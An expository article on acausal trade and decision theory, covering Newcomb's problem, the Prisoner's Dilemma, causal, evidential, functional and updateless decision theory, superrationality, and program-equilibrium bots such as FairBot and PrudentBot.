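# Acausal trade between agents who predict one another, and whether a later agent can have reason to reward or punish an earlier choice

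## Games with predictors and the theories that disagree about them

Acausal trade is a proposed exchange between agents who cannot affect or contact each other. Each agent does what the other wants because it expects the other's conduct to depend on its own. The Alignment Forum's *Acausal Trade*, a reference entry on an online forum for AI research, illustrates the idea with two programs that never interact. One program's goal needs time above all, while the other's needs space. Suppose the program that needs time is running somewhere with plenty of space. It can do little for its own goal there but a great deal for the other's, and it will help if it expects that the other program would do the same for it in a place with plenty of time.

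The same reasoning can apply to agents who act at different times. An earlier agent predicts what a later agent will do and chooses accordingly, and the later agent then decides whether to reward or punish that choice. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment in which a future machine punishes people who did not help to create it.

Both versions depend on a question in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given its beliefs and goals. When an agent asks what would happen if it chose differently, which other facts should it let vary with the choice? Philosophers have argued about this mainly through two small problems, the Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's problem.

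### The Prisoner's Dilemma

According to the Alignment Forum entry, the concept of acausal trade emerged from the debate over how two players could cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. The players sit in separate rooms, cannot communicate, and each choose once whether to cooperate or defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses the following payoffs, with the row player's payoff first in each pair.

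| | Other player cooperates | Other player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row player cooperates** | (2, 2) | (0, 3) |
| **Row player defects** | (3, 0) | (1, 1) |

Both players do better if they both cooperate (2, 2) than if they both defect (1, 1). But each player gains one unit by defecting whatever the other does, getting 3 instead of 2 against a cooperator and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Decision theorists therefore say that defection dominates cooperation.

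Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal effects. Let p be the probability that the other player cooperates. A player's move has no influence on what happens in the other room, so a player who follows CDT uses the same p to assess both options. Cooperating has an expected payoff of 2p, and defecting has an expected payoff of 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1. Defecting is better by 1 at every value of p, so this player defects.

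Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that one should choose the act that would be the best news about the outcome. If two players think alike, one's move can be evidence about the other's. Suppose the other player's move matches one's own with probability q, whichever move one makes. Cooperating then yields 2 with probability q and 0 otherwise, an average of 2q. Defecting yields 1 with probability q and 3 otherwise, an average of 3 − 2q. Cooperating has the higher average when q exceeds 0.75. Soares and Fallenstein mention an opponent who matches 90% of the time, against whom cooperating averages 1.8 and defecting averages 1.2. At q = 0.5, the other player's move is unrelated to one's own, and a follower of EDT also defects.

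The theories disagree most sharply when the players are psychological twins, who know that they reason in the same way and will reach the same conclusion, so q is 1 or very near it. A follower of EDT cooperates, while a follower of CDT still defects because neither twin's decision affects the other's. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, cooperating with a twin is "auspicious but not efficacious", meaning that it is a sign of a good outcome but does not help cause it.

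### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the second problem in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb, who devised it. A person faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). A predictor is an agent who forecasts another's choice and acts on the forecast. Before she chooses, a predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, or left it empty if he expected her to take both. His past forecasts have been reliable, and she knows all of this.

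Let a be the predictor's accuracy, which is the same whether people take one box or two. Given that she takes one box, her expected winnings are $1,000,000 × a. Given that she takes both, they are $1,000 + $1,000,000 × (1 − a). One-boxing therefore has the higher conditional expectation when 2a > 1.001, which means an accuracy above 50.05%, only slightly better than a coin toss. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets the accuracy at 99%, which gives $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

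A follower of CDT calculates the values differently. The box is already full or empty, and her choice can't change that. If p is her probability that it is full, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000 × p and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. She therefore takes both boxes, but a good predictor will have foreseen this, so she usually leaves with $1,000.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and separately David Lewis, observed that a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins is a Newcomb problem for each of them. The twin's cooperation corresponds to the full box, and the extra unit from defecting corresponds to the visible $1,000. The two thresholds (75% and 50.05%) differ only because the stakes differ. If the other side's favourable act is worth b, and defecting or taking both boxes adds a sure gain of c, the required accuracy is ½(1 + c/b).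 The gain c is half of b in the payoff table above and a thousandth of b in Newcomb's problem.

### What each theory holds fixed

CDT, EDT and the newer theories described below share most of their machinery. Each tells an agent to list the possible outcomes of an act, weight the value of every outcome by its probability, and choose the act with the highest total. Yudkowsky and Soares write this as

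EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o),

where U(o) is the value of outcome o and the hooked arrow means roughly "if I did a, o would come about". The theories part ways over how to read the arrow.

A follower of CDT imagines acting differently, changes only what the act would cause, and holds everything else fixed. The computer scientist Judea Pearl made this procedure precise. One draws a graph of causes and effects, removes the arrows that lead into the act, sets the act directly, and recalculates only what lies downstream. A forecast made yesterday is not downstream of today's choice, so it does not change.

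A follower of EDT holds fixed only what she has already observed. She supposes that she performs the act and revises her other beliefs as she would on learning a new fact. Her beliefs about anything correlated with the act may change, including beliefs about past events. This is the standard version of EDT, but some evidential theorists reach different verdicts. Ellery Eells argued that an agent who reflects on her own beliefs and desires already has any evidence her act could give her about the prediction, so she would take both boxes under EDT too.

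Functional decision theory (FDT) is the view that one should choose as if fixing the output of one's decision procedure wherever it is run or predicted. Its followers treat a decision as the output of a mathematical function whose inputs are beliefs, goals and observations. They imagine the function giving a different output, change everything that depends on that output, and hold everything else fixed. A twin's move therefore changes, and so does the forecast of anyone who worked out what the function would yield. FDT has replaced its forerunner, timeless decision theory (TDT), which Yudkowsky (2010) presented in *Timeless Decision Theory* as an extension of decision theory over causal networks, with the agent's decision as the output of a computation that other processes may share. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge FDT's weak point. Logic determines a function's output on a given input,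 so imagining a different output means imagining something impossible, and nobody yet has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions.

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is the view that an agent should follow the policy that looked best before she made her present observations. A policy is a rule that specifies what an agent does in each situation she might observe. A follower of UDT therefore does not hold even her observations fixed when she compares options. She ranks whole policies by her earlier beliefs, then does what the best one prescribes for what she now sees. Wei Dai proposed the idea in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), partly as an attempt to reconstruct TDT before Yudkowsky had published it. Dai asked what would happen in every program that calls the agent's algorithm if the algorithm returned one answer to a given input instead of another.

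Dai's original version chose an answer for each input separately, and he later changed it to choose whole policies. On LessWrong, the forum where Dai published the theory, *Updateless Decision Theory* explains the change with a coin toss. Someone shows the agent how the coin landed, offers it $10 or $20, and simulates what it would have chosen had the coin landed the other way. If the two choices differ, the agent gets nothing. An agent that decides each case separately may take the $10 if it started out expecting its simulated self to do the same. An agent that picks one policy for both cases takes $20 in both. Choosing by policy also matters when the agent can already see how someone has treated it, as in Parfit's hitchhiker and the transparent version of Newcomb's problem.

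FDT and UDT overlap a good deal. Yudkowsky and Soares say their preferred formulation of FDT also chooses among policies. The main remaining difference is technical. The published form of FDT alters a variable in a graph, as CDT does, while Dai's approach stays closer to EDT's conditional probabilities.

### Causing, being evidence for, and being the output of the same procedure

Much confusion about acausal trade comes from failing to distinguish three ways one thing can be connected to another. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the differences using pocket calculators.

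When a scribe writes down what a calculator displays, the display causes what she writes. Had the display been different, she would have written something different, and a physical process connects the screen to her pen. This is causal dependence, the only kind of dependence that causal decision theory (CDT) takes into account.

Now suppose the calculator in Paris is pink and a calculator in Tokyo happens to be pink too. If calculators in the two cities matched in colour often enough, seeing one's colour would be evidence about the other's. But the connection would be only statistical, so nobody could control the colour of one by choosing the colour of the other. If the scribe had bought a green calculator, the one in Tokyo would still be pink.

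Suppose two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe are both adding 6288 and 1048. Someone who sees 7336 on one screen can be fairly sure that the other shows 7336 too. No signal passes between the calculators, so neither causes the other's answer. Both might have pink casings by coincidence, but their answers match because they compute the same function. If that function had a different value, both displays would show that value instead. Yudkowsky and Soares call this subjunctive dependence. The calculators don't need a common maker, since humans and a distant alien species could discover arithmetic independently and build machines that agree.

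The relation also holds, though more weakly, when a fault might spoil one calculator's answer or when a predictor has only a rough model of the person she is forecasting.

More than one of these relations can hold at once. The scribe's note depends on the display both causally and subjunctively, and Yudkowsky and Soares treat causal dependence as a special case of subjunctive dependence. In all three examples, one thing is evidence of another, provided that the colours coincide regularly enough to learn from, so a correlation alone does not show what explains it.

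The smoking lesion problem, which Brian Skyrms described in 1980, shows why the difference matters for choice. In an imaginary world, smoking does not cause cancer, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and, in 99% of those who have it, a fatal cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion develop the disease. The agent values smoking at $1,000 and escaping cancer at $1,000,000. On the standard version of EDT she abstains, because smoking would be bad news about the lesion. A follower of CDT smokes. A follower of FDT also smokes, because the lesion, unlike the predictor in Newcomb's problem, does not run or model anyone's decision procedure. In Newcomb's problem, FDT and EDT lead to the same choice.

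| | Dilemma with a twin | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **CDT** | Defect | Take both boxes | Smoke |
| **EDT (standard version)** | Cooperate | Take one box | Abstain |
| **FDT** | Cooperate | Take one box | Smoke |

### The state of opinion

Philosophers remain divided over Newcomb's problem. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Newcomb's Problem* quotes Nozick's report that nearly everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over which answer it was. In the *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, 39% of 1,071 academic philosophers favoured taking both boxes and 31% favoured taking one, while the rest were undecided or held another view. Decision theorists favoured taking both boxes, the causal answer, much more strongly, by 73% to 21%, though there were only 48 of them.

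CDT has long been the academic standard. Soares and Fallenstein, who reject it, call it that and point out that economists and game theorists reason the same way. Wedgwood, in *Gandalf's Solution to the Newcomb Problem*, names EDT as CDT's most prominent rival in recent philosophical debate. TDT, FDT and UDT developed largely outside philosophy departments, on LessWrong and at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the safety of advanced AI.

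The theories disagree partly about what makes a choice rational. Yudkowsky and Soares judge a decision theory by how well its followers fare, and in Newcomb's problem people who take one box fare better. Most causal theorists accept this but reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, and that someone facing the two boxes still gets $1,000 more by taking both.

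## How two agents could trade without contact

The proposal that agents could trade without contact was first made about people who think alike. Later writers extended it to strangers who want different things.

### Superrationality

In *Metamagical Themas*, a collection of his *Scientific American* columns, Hofstadter (1985) imagined an oil trillionaire who writes to twenty leading rational thinkers. Each has 48 hours to claim a billion dollars by telegram, but a sender gets the money only if theirs is the only telegram to arrive. The players don't know who the others are and may not try to find out, and the winner may not share the prize.

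A player who sends nothing cannot win, but if all twenty send a telegram, nobody wins. Hofstadter proposes that each player roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if one particular number comes up. If every player sends with probability p, the chance that exactly one telegram arrives is 20p(1 − p)¹⁹, which is highest at p = 1/20. Somebody then wins about 38% of the time, and each player's chance is a little under 2%.

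This answer relies on Hofstadter's idea of superrationality, that similar reasoners should choose as if choosing for all of them. Superrational players are rational, know that the others are too, know that the others know it, and so on. Hofstadter argued that if reasoning alone determines the right choice, everyone who reasons correctly must reach the same one, just as two schoolchildren in distant counties who correctly divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. A player can therefore ignore every case in which the players follow different rules, and choose the rule that would serve her best if all twenty followed it.

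Hofstadter applied the same reasoning to answers that the other players have already sealed in envelopes. A player who switches from defecting to cooperating should change her mind about what the envelopes contain, even though her switch does not alter their contents. Similarly, a pupil who corrects her answer from 49 to 39 will expect to find 39 on her classmates' papers, without thinking that her correction changed what they wrote.

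In 1983 Hofstadter ran a real game with twenty friends. Each friend chose once whether to cooperate or defect, and that choice applied in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma against each of the other nineteen. In each pairing, two cooperators earned $3 each and two defectors earned $1 each. If only one defected, the defector earned $5 and the cooperator got nothing. Universal cooperation would have paid everyone $57, and universal defection $19. Hofstadter expected most of his friends to see those as the only two possible outcomes and therefore cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so each defector earned $43 and each cooperator $15.

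One of the defectors, Sidney Nagel, reasoned that nothing he did would affect the others, so he might as well treat their answers as fixed. That is the argument of causal decision theory (CDT). The cooperators didn't give the reasons Hofstadter had hoped for either. One tossed a coin, for example, and another did not want an international journal to name him as a defector.

The experiment is therefore poor evidence that real people reason superrationally, though it is slight evidence of a weaker kind of dependence between their choices. Of the first seven friends to reply, five defected. At that rate, about fourteen of the twenty would defect, and fourteen did. A single match could be luck, but Hofstadter offers the plausible explanation that people under similar pressures tend to divide in similar proportions, even when none of them influences another.

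Superrational cooperation is also vulnerable to doubt. In a game that Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf devised, each of twenty people can push a button and receive $100. If nobody pushes, everyone gets $1,000, but if anyone does, those who refrained get nothing. Refraining has the higher average payoff only if there is more than a 10% chance that all nineteen others refrain. If each of them independently has a 12% chance of pushing, that chance is about 9%. A player who notices herself wavering has reason to think that the others are wavering too, which makes pushing more attractive to all of them.

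### Drescher's subjunctive reciprocity

Leslie (1991) imagined a double in the other half of the universe who does whatever Leslie does. If Leslie wants a bird killed over there, he need only throw a stone in the right way here. He called this "quasi-causing" and thought it as good as true causation for making sure something gets done.

In *Good and Real*, Drescher (2006) treated choice and ethics as compatible with a purely mechanical universe. He called superrational cooperation "subjunctive reciprocity", and the ethics he based on it is called "acausal subjunctive morality". "Subjunctive" refers to what would be true if an agent acted a certain way, whether or not the act would cause it.

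Drescher explained the idea with an example in a 2009 conference talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. In a deterministic universe, some possible states of the universe a billion years ago would lead, by the laws of physics, to his right hand being up now, and others would not. If he wants the past state to have been of the first kind, he only has to raise his hand. Drescher argued that he has as much choice about which kind of state it was as he has about his hand, even though raising his hand doesn't change the past or cause anything in it.

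He then applied this to a Prisoner's Dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays each player $99 and mutual defection pays each $1. If only one player cooperates, the defector gets $100 and the cooperator gets nothing. Both players reason well enough to find the correct choice, and both know this. If cooperating is correct for one player, it is correct for the other, so each can cooperate for the sake of the other's cooperation, even though neither choice causes the other.

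Drescher then turned to ethics. The person an agent helps need not be the one who helps her. Her decision whether to help a stranger may correspond to somebody else's decision whether to help her, even if the two helpers never hear of each other. She could then have a self-interested reason to follow something like the Golden Rule, even when the help she gives causes her a net loss.

Drescher acknowledged that he had no formal theory of the "would be" relation, and that he assumed everyone involved was perfectly rational and knew the others were too. He said it was an open question whether enough of the relation holds among people of ordinary rationality.

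### Partners with different goals

Acausal trade requires less similarity between agents than superrationality does. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) distinguishes superrational agents, whose choices are linked by the resemblance between their ways of deciding, from trading partners, who need only have models of each other. One partner may therefore be able to predict the other's choice without resembling it much.

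The partners must want different things, or at least different things in different places, since otherwise they would have little to exchange. Oesterheld argues that they can still reason alike. A decision theory tells an agent how to pursue its goals, whatever they are, so two agents could follow the same theory even if they had nothing else in common.

He gives the example of an agent who cares only about reducing suffering and lives where there is hardly any left. With her remaining resources, she could achieve one more unit of what she wants or create 100 units of value for distant agents who care about art and science. Elsewhere, an agent who cares about art may live in a world full of both art and misery, so each agent could do far more for the other's goal than for her own.

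### One exchange, step by step

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, gives a simple example of trade between two civilisations that cannot exchange signals. Civilisation A values animal welfare, and civilisation B values beautiful paperclips.

First, each agent models the other. A considers what other civilisations might exist and how they would make decisions, and concludes that one like B is likely enough to take into account. B reaches a similar conclusion about A. In the usual account, each side simulates the other, though Critch thinks reasoning about the other side would take much less computation.

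A's model of B also has to include what B wants, and A must be able to supply it. Suppose A has already done most of what it can for the animals within its reach. It could turn some metal into paperclips with little harm to them. B has places where animals could live well, and letting them live there would only slightly reduce the number of paperclips it could make.

A must then work out whether what B does depends on what A does. Suppose B looks after animals if it predicts that A will make paperclips, and doesn't otherwise. B has probably predicted A's choice correctly, so there are probably happy animals in B's territory if A makes the paperclips, and none if A keeps its metal.

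So A makes some paperclips. B has been reasoning in the same way about A and looks after some animals. Neither has come to care about what the other values, and neither will ever see what the other has done.

The exchange works only if both sides can predict each other. If A couldn't tell B's rule from a policy of never giving, A would act the same way whichever B adopted. B would then gain nothing from its rule, and A could no longer expect B to follow it.

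Critch presents this pair as the standard story and then disputes its importance. He argues that a civilisation would do better to produce what many others value, so that all of them reward it together, than to trade with one partner at a time. He thinks the norms that such civilisations could agree on matter even more. Under any of these arrangements, each civilisation would still need some reason to expect that what others do depends on what it does. It is easiest to see how strong that reason must be when there are only two parties.

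### When giving is worthwhile

Let c be what A loses by giving, and b what A gains if B gives. Both are measured in what A values, here animal welfare, so nobody has to compare the value of a paperclip with the value of a happy animal. Let p1 be the probability that B gives if A gives, and p0 the probability that B gives if A withholds.

If A gives, its expected gain is p1 × b − c. If A withholds, its expected gain is p0 × b. Giving is better when

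p1 × b − c > p0 × b,

which rearranges to

(p1 − p0) × b > c.

The dependence, p1 − p0, is how much more likely B is to give if A gives than if A withholds. With b = 10 and c = 2, the dependence must exceed 0.2. The table shows four possible partners with these values of b and c.

| How B behaves | p1 | p0 | Dependence | A's average if it gives | A's average if it withholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
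| Almost always gives, whatever A does | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | 7.5 | 9.5 |
| Responds slightly to A's choice | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 4 | 5 |
| Responds more strongly | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 4 | 3 |
| Seldom gives, and never to a withholder | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |

A has no reason to give to the most generous partner. That B is 95% likely to look after the animals in any case, so A would lose 2 units by making paperclips and gain nothing extra. The partner in the last row gives only a quarter of the time when A gives, but never gives otherwise, so A does better by giving. At these stakes A should never give to a partner who is at least 80% likely to give anyway, because the dependence can't then be above 0.2.

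The trade must pass the same test for B, based on what B would gain and give up. A trade that looks good to A may still fail because B gains too little or doubts that A's conduct depends on B's.

Oesterheld derives the same condition from conditional probabilities. In his example, each agent is 80% likely to do whatever the other does, so the dependence is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 and the benefit must be more than five-thirds of the cost. More generally, suppose B predicts A's choice with accuracy a, whichever choice A makes, and gives exactly when it predicts that A will give. Then p1 = a, p0 = 1 − a, and the dependence is 2a − 1. Giving is worthwhile when a exceeds ½(1 + c/b), the same threshold as in Newcomb's problem and the Prisoner's Dilemma. With b = 10 and c = 2, B's predictions must be right more than 60% of the time.

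Knowing too much about a partner can remove the reason to cooperate. Oesterheld describes a game for twenty similar players in which each can either add $2 to everyone else's payoff or add $5 to her own. Cooperating has the higher average payoff if it makes each of the other nineteen at least 14 percentage points likelier to cooperate, since 19 × $2 × 0.14 is $5.32. Suppose a postal worker who predicts these games almost perfectly tells a player that eighteen of the others will defect. Her own choice can then hardly change her estimate of what the others will do, so she defects. She would defect for the same reason if he had told her that everyone else would cooperate. If he tells every player what the others will do, nearly all of them defect and they all end up poorer.

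Drescher and Oesterheld both think she should still cooperate. Their reasons concern which policy an agent should follow before she learns such facts, and the condition above doesn't account for them.

### What causal decision theory makes of it

If A follows CDT, she would reject the scheme. Her paperclips have no effect on B, so she takes p1 and p0 to be equal, and withholding is better by c however generous B is. If both civilisations follow CDT, both withhold and gain nothing, when each could have gained 10 − 2 = 8.

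There is one limited exception. Oesterheld imagines that a perfect predictor will copy a woman tonight and make her play a donation game against her copies tomorrow. Even if she follows CDT and cares only about her own winnings, she has good reason to commit herself today to cooperating, by self-hypnosis if necessary. Her copies don't exist yet, so her commitment will cause them to cooperate too. But A can't do the same with a civilisation B that never receives any information from A, because nothing A does now will affect any model B has of it.

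EDT and FDT both allow acausal trade, but they count different things as dependence. Under EDT, any correlation between the two agents' choices can matter, while FDT requires B's giving to depend on A's decision procedure. The two theories agree in Critch's example because B predicts A's decision. They could disagree if a shared physical condition had made both civilisations generous, since that case would resemble the smoking lesion problem.

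### Backing out at the last moment

If A believes that B has already made its forecast, why should A still go through with the trade? A could let B predict generosity and then keep the metal.

The usual reply is that B forecasts what A will finally do, including any change of mind. If A would back out, a good predictor will forecast that A withholds. If B's forecasts are 90% accurate, A can expect 9 − 2 = 7 units if it gives, but only 1 unit if it plans to back out.

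Hofstadter faced the same objection to his telegram game. A player whose roll means she shouldn't send a telegram may feel that she has nothing to lose by sending one anyway. If the other nineteen abide by their dice, she would have a 38% chance of winning a billion dollars. But the others can reason the same way, and if they do, all twenty send telegrams. Hofstadter replied that someone who ignores the die never really decided to abide by it. For players with weaker wills, he suggested a button that rolls the die and irrevocably acts on the result.

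An agent might instead look for a rule that exempts it. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everybody to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Nobody else has a reason to adopt this rule, and a player called Dana who thinks as Dennis does will arrive at a rule that excuses Dana. Half-hearted giving fails in a similar way among agents who think alike, because an agent that looks for the least it can get away with giving should expect the others to do the same.

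The reply's strength depends on how well B predicts A. If B can detect A's plans but not a last-minute reversal, A gains by cheating, because B is just as likely to give to a cheat as to an honest trader. The reply also won't persuade a causal decision theorist, who will say, as in Newcomb's problem, that once B has made its forecast, A is 2 units better off keeping its metal.

### Caring about beings one will never meet

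An agent might also care about places it can never visit or beings that may not exist, as people do. People give money to strangers abroad and wish that those who died in ancient wars had not suffered. A report that somebody has destroyed an ancient artefact can upset them even when they suspect the artefact never existed.

For the trade to work, A has to care about the animals in B's territory, but it doesn't have to care about B. It may care about those animals for the same reasons it cares about animals at home. If A cares only about animals it can see, B has nothing to offer it.

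Oesterheld accepts that this rules out some agents, and he treats concern for distant places as a precondition for cooperating with agents there. He also points out that most people in rich countries would rescue a child drowning in a nearby pond but give little to distant charities. Such partial concern makes trade harder but does not rule it out. If A values distant animals 30% as much as nearby ones, the benefit falls from 10 to 3, and the dependence must be above about 0.67 instead of 0.2.

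### How this differs from ordinary trade

In ordinary trade, one side's conduct causes the other's. A merchant who delivers good cloth gets paid and keeps her customers. If she cheats, her buyers may warn others, refuse to deal with her again or take her to court. All of these responses depend on somebody finding out what she did.

Acausal traders have none of these. Robert Axelrod, known for showing how well cooperative strategies do in repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas, was one of Hofstadter's twenty friends. He defected because he saw no reason to cooperate in a game played only once.

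Ordinary trading partners respond to what they observe, so a trader can gain by just appearing cooperative and has no such incentive to give help that nobody will notice. Oesterheld mentions governments that promote international agreements with little substance. Acausal traders don't observe each other, so appearing cooperative doesn't help them. A gains from making paperclips only to the extent that B's behavior depends on whether A actually makes them.

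A also cannot check its estimates of p1 and p0 against experience, because it never discovers whether B looked after any animals. A merchant, by contrast, soon learns whether her customers pay, and she can stop supplying those who don't.

B gives only if it predicts that A will give. This rule resembles tit for tat, the strategy of copying the other player's last move in a repeated game. But a tit-for-tat player has already seen the move she copies, while B has to predict A's choice, which may itself depend on A's prediction of B.

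## How agents can predict each other without endless regress

In Critch's example, civilisation B looks after animals if it predicts that civilisation A will make paperclips. Suppose A makes paperclips only if it predicts that B will look after animals. If they predict by simulation, A has to simulate B. The simulated B has to predict what A will do, so it simulates A, and that A simulates B again. Each simulation depends on the result of the one inside it, so none ever finishes.

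The regress arises only when each side's action depends on a forecast of the other's. The predictor in Newcomb's problem can simulate a person who simply decides to take one box, because she doesn't simulate him first. If A made paperclips unconditionally, B could predict that in one step, but A would then also be making them for civilisations that never give anything in return.

A second difficulty would remain even with unlimited computing power. The two matching rules are equally consistent with both civilisations giving and with both withholding, so a solution to the regress must also determine which happens.

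### Programs that read each other

Researchers study this problem in a game where each player submits a computer program to choose her move. Each program receives the other's source code as input and can examine or run it. In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz introduced the term program equilibrium for a pair of programs where neither player could do better by submitting a different program while the other's stayed the same. The programs described below play the Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs used earlier: 2 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, when only one player defects, 3 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator.

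The oldest solution replaces prediction with a comparison of source code. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 described a program that cooperates if the opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. A player who faces this program earns 2 by submitting the same program and at most 1 by submitting anything else, so two copies form an equilibrium. But Critch points out in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that changing a comment in one copy, which has no effect on how the program runs, makes the two versions defect against each other. The players would have to agree on the exact text in advance, which acausal traders cannot do.

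### Simulation that sometimes stops

Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, proposed a program that does depend on prediction but needs only two instructions:

1. With a small probability e, cooperate outright.
2. Otherwise, run the opponent's program against this one and copy its move.

When two such programs meet, each run has a chance e of ending the chain of simulations. The probability that a chain lasts more than n runs is (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks towards zero as n grows. With e = 0.1, a chain lasts ten runs on average, and only about one in 200 lasts more than fifty. The program at the end of the chain cooperates, the program that was running it copies that move, and so on back to the start. Both players' programs therefore always cooperate.

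If a player submits a program that always defects, her opponent cooperates with probability e. She earns 3e + 1(1 − e) = 1 + 2e on average, which is less than the 2 she would earn by cooperating as long as e is below one half. Under the same condition, a program that defects with probability d earns 2 − d(1 − 2e), which is highest when d is zero. A program can't cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game, because it receives the same input in both.

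This condition is equivalent to the earlier one for giving. The opponent always cooperates with a cooperator and cooperates with a defector with probability e, so the dependence is 1 − e. With these payoffs, the dependence must exceed one half. Lowering e reduces what a defector earns but lengthens the simulations. At e = 0.01, a constant defector earns 1.02 on average, but a chain of simulations lasts an average of 100 runs.

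Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat. Its outright cooperation corresponds to tit for tat's opening move, and its simulation of the opponent takes the place of the previous round. Because the program responds only to what its opponent does, differences in the wording or layout of their code don't matter.

### Three or more players

The method can break down when a program has to simulate several others. With three players, each run starts 2(1 − e) further runs on average. When e is below one half, this average is more than one, so the simulations can multiply without end.

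Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, solved this by giving each program a list of random numbers. The program reads the list until it finds a number below e, and the position of that number determines how many imaginary rounds it simulates. It then runs the other programs on shortened lists, which places them at earlier rounds, so no chain of simulations can be longer than the first program's number of rounds. If the programs repeat every calculation, their average running time is infinite for small e, even though they are certain to halt. Storing and reusing the results makes the average finite.

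If the programs share the same random list, they can sustain any achievable payoffs that give each player more than the others could hold her down to. If each program has a private list, they can't sustain some of these payoffs. Cooper and colleagues give the example of three pirates with 30 gold pieces, who get 10 each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects can take 14, but any two pirates can hire lawyers and force a split of 9 each. Without shared randomness, one pirate can submit a program that defects three-quarters of the time. The others' simulations also show him defecting three-quarters of the time, but not necessarily when he really does. He averages more than 10.6 pieces, so the split of 10 each is not stable.

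Private lists of random numbers are enough when each player's act changes everyone's payoff by an amount that doesn't depend on what the other players do. Acausal trade usually has this form, because B's gift is worth the same to A whether or not A gives. This matters because agents who have never been in contact would find it hard to agree on a shared source of random numbers.

### FairBot and Löb's theorem

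A program can also try to prove what its opponent will do instead of running the opponent's code. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) studied a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with it, and otherwise defects. Its proofs use Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can express claims about programs and about what can be proved from the axioms themselves.

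Two FairBots seem to face the same regress, since each needs a proof about a program that is itself looking for a proof. A result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they nevertheless cooperate. Write □P for "there is a proof of P". The theorem says:

If the axioms prove □P → P, then they prove P.

The condition □P → P means that if P has a proof, then P is true. Löb's theorem implies that the axioms can prove this condition only for statements they can prove anyway, even though it only expresses that their proofs can be trusted. For example, if they could prove that a proof of 0 = 1 would make 0 = 1 true, they would also prove 0 = 1. This is why a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

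Let X be the statement that the first FairBot cooperates with the second, and Y the statement that the second cooperates with the first. Peano arithmetic can prove each of the following steps from the programs' code.

1. If there is a proof of X, the second FairBot cooperates, so □X → Y. For the same reason, □Y → X.
2. If X and Y both have proofs, then both are true: (□X and □Y) → (X and Y).
3. A proof of "X and Y" yields a proof of each part: □(X and Y) → (□X and □Y).
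4. Steps 2 and 3 together give □(X and Y) → (X and Y).
5. By Löb's theorem, the axioms prove "X and Y".

Each FairBot's search therefore finds a proof that the other cooperates, and both cooperate without running each other. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this in an unpublished draft.

If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. A player facing FairBot can therefore earn 2 by cooperating and at most 1 by defecting. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) uses the same reasoning to present a pair of FairBots as a program equilibrium.

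The proof doesn't depend on mutual cooperation being better than mutual defection. In *49*, an episode of Filan's podcast (Filan 2026), Oesterheld points out that swapping "cooperate" and "defect" reverses the outcome. If two programs each defect when they find a proof that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, then both defect. Filan compares this to a self-fulfilling prophecy, which can be good or bad depending on what the programs try to prove.

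### PrudentBot and partners who always give

FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, so it earns 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. This is like making paperclips for a civilisation that would look after animals anyway.

Barasz and colleagues defend exploiting a partner that always cooperates with the example of a person with a cold who would rather stay at home than infect her friends. The virus could mutate and make her much sicker, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates, yet nobody thinks she should reciprocate by going out and spreading it.

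They therefore designed PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent cooperates with it and that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. For the second proof, PrudentBot may also assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent. It needs this assumption to show, for example, that FairBot defects against such a program, because it has to rule out a proof that the program cooperates.

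PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots, defects against unconditional cooperators, and never cooperates with a program that defects against it. It needs the test against a third program to tell FairBot from an unconditional cooperator. Barasz and colleagues showed that a program of this logical type can't distinguish the two by considering only how its opponent treats it, because both provably cooperate with it.

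| Program | Against an exact copy | Against a reworded copy | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exact-match program** | Cooperates | Defects | Defects | Defects |
| **Stopping simulation** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects with probability 1 − e |
| **FairBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects |
| **PrudentBot** | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defects | Defects |

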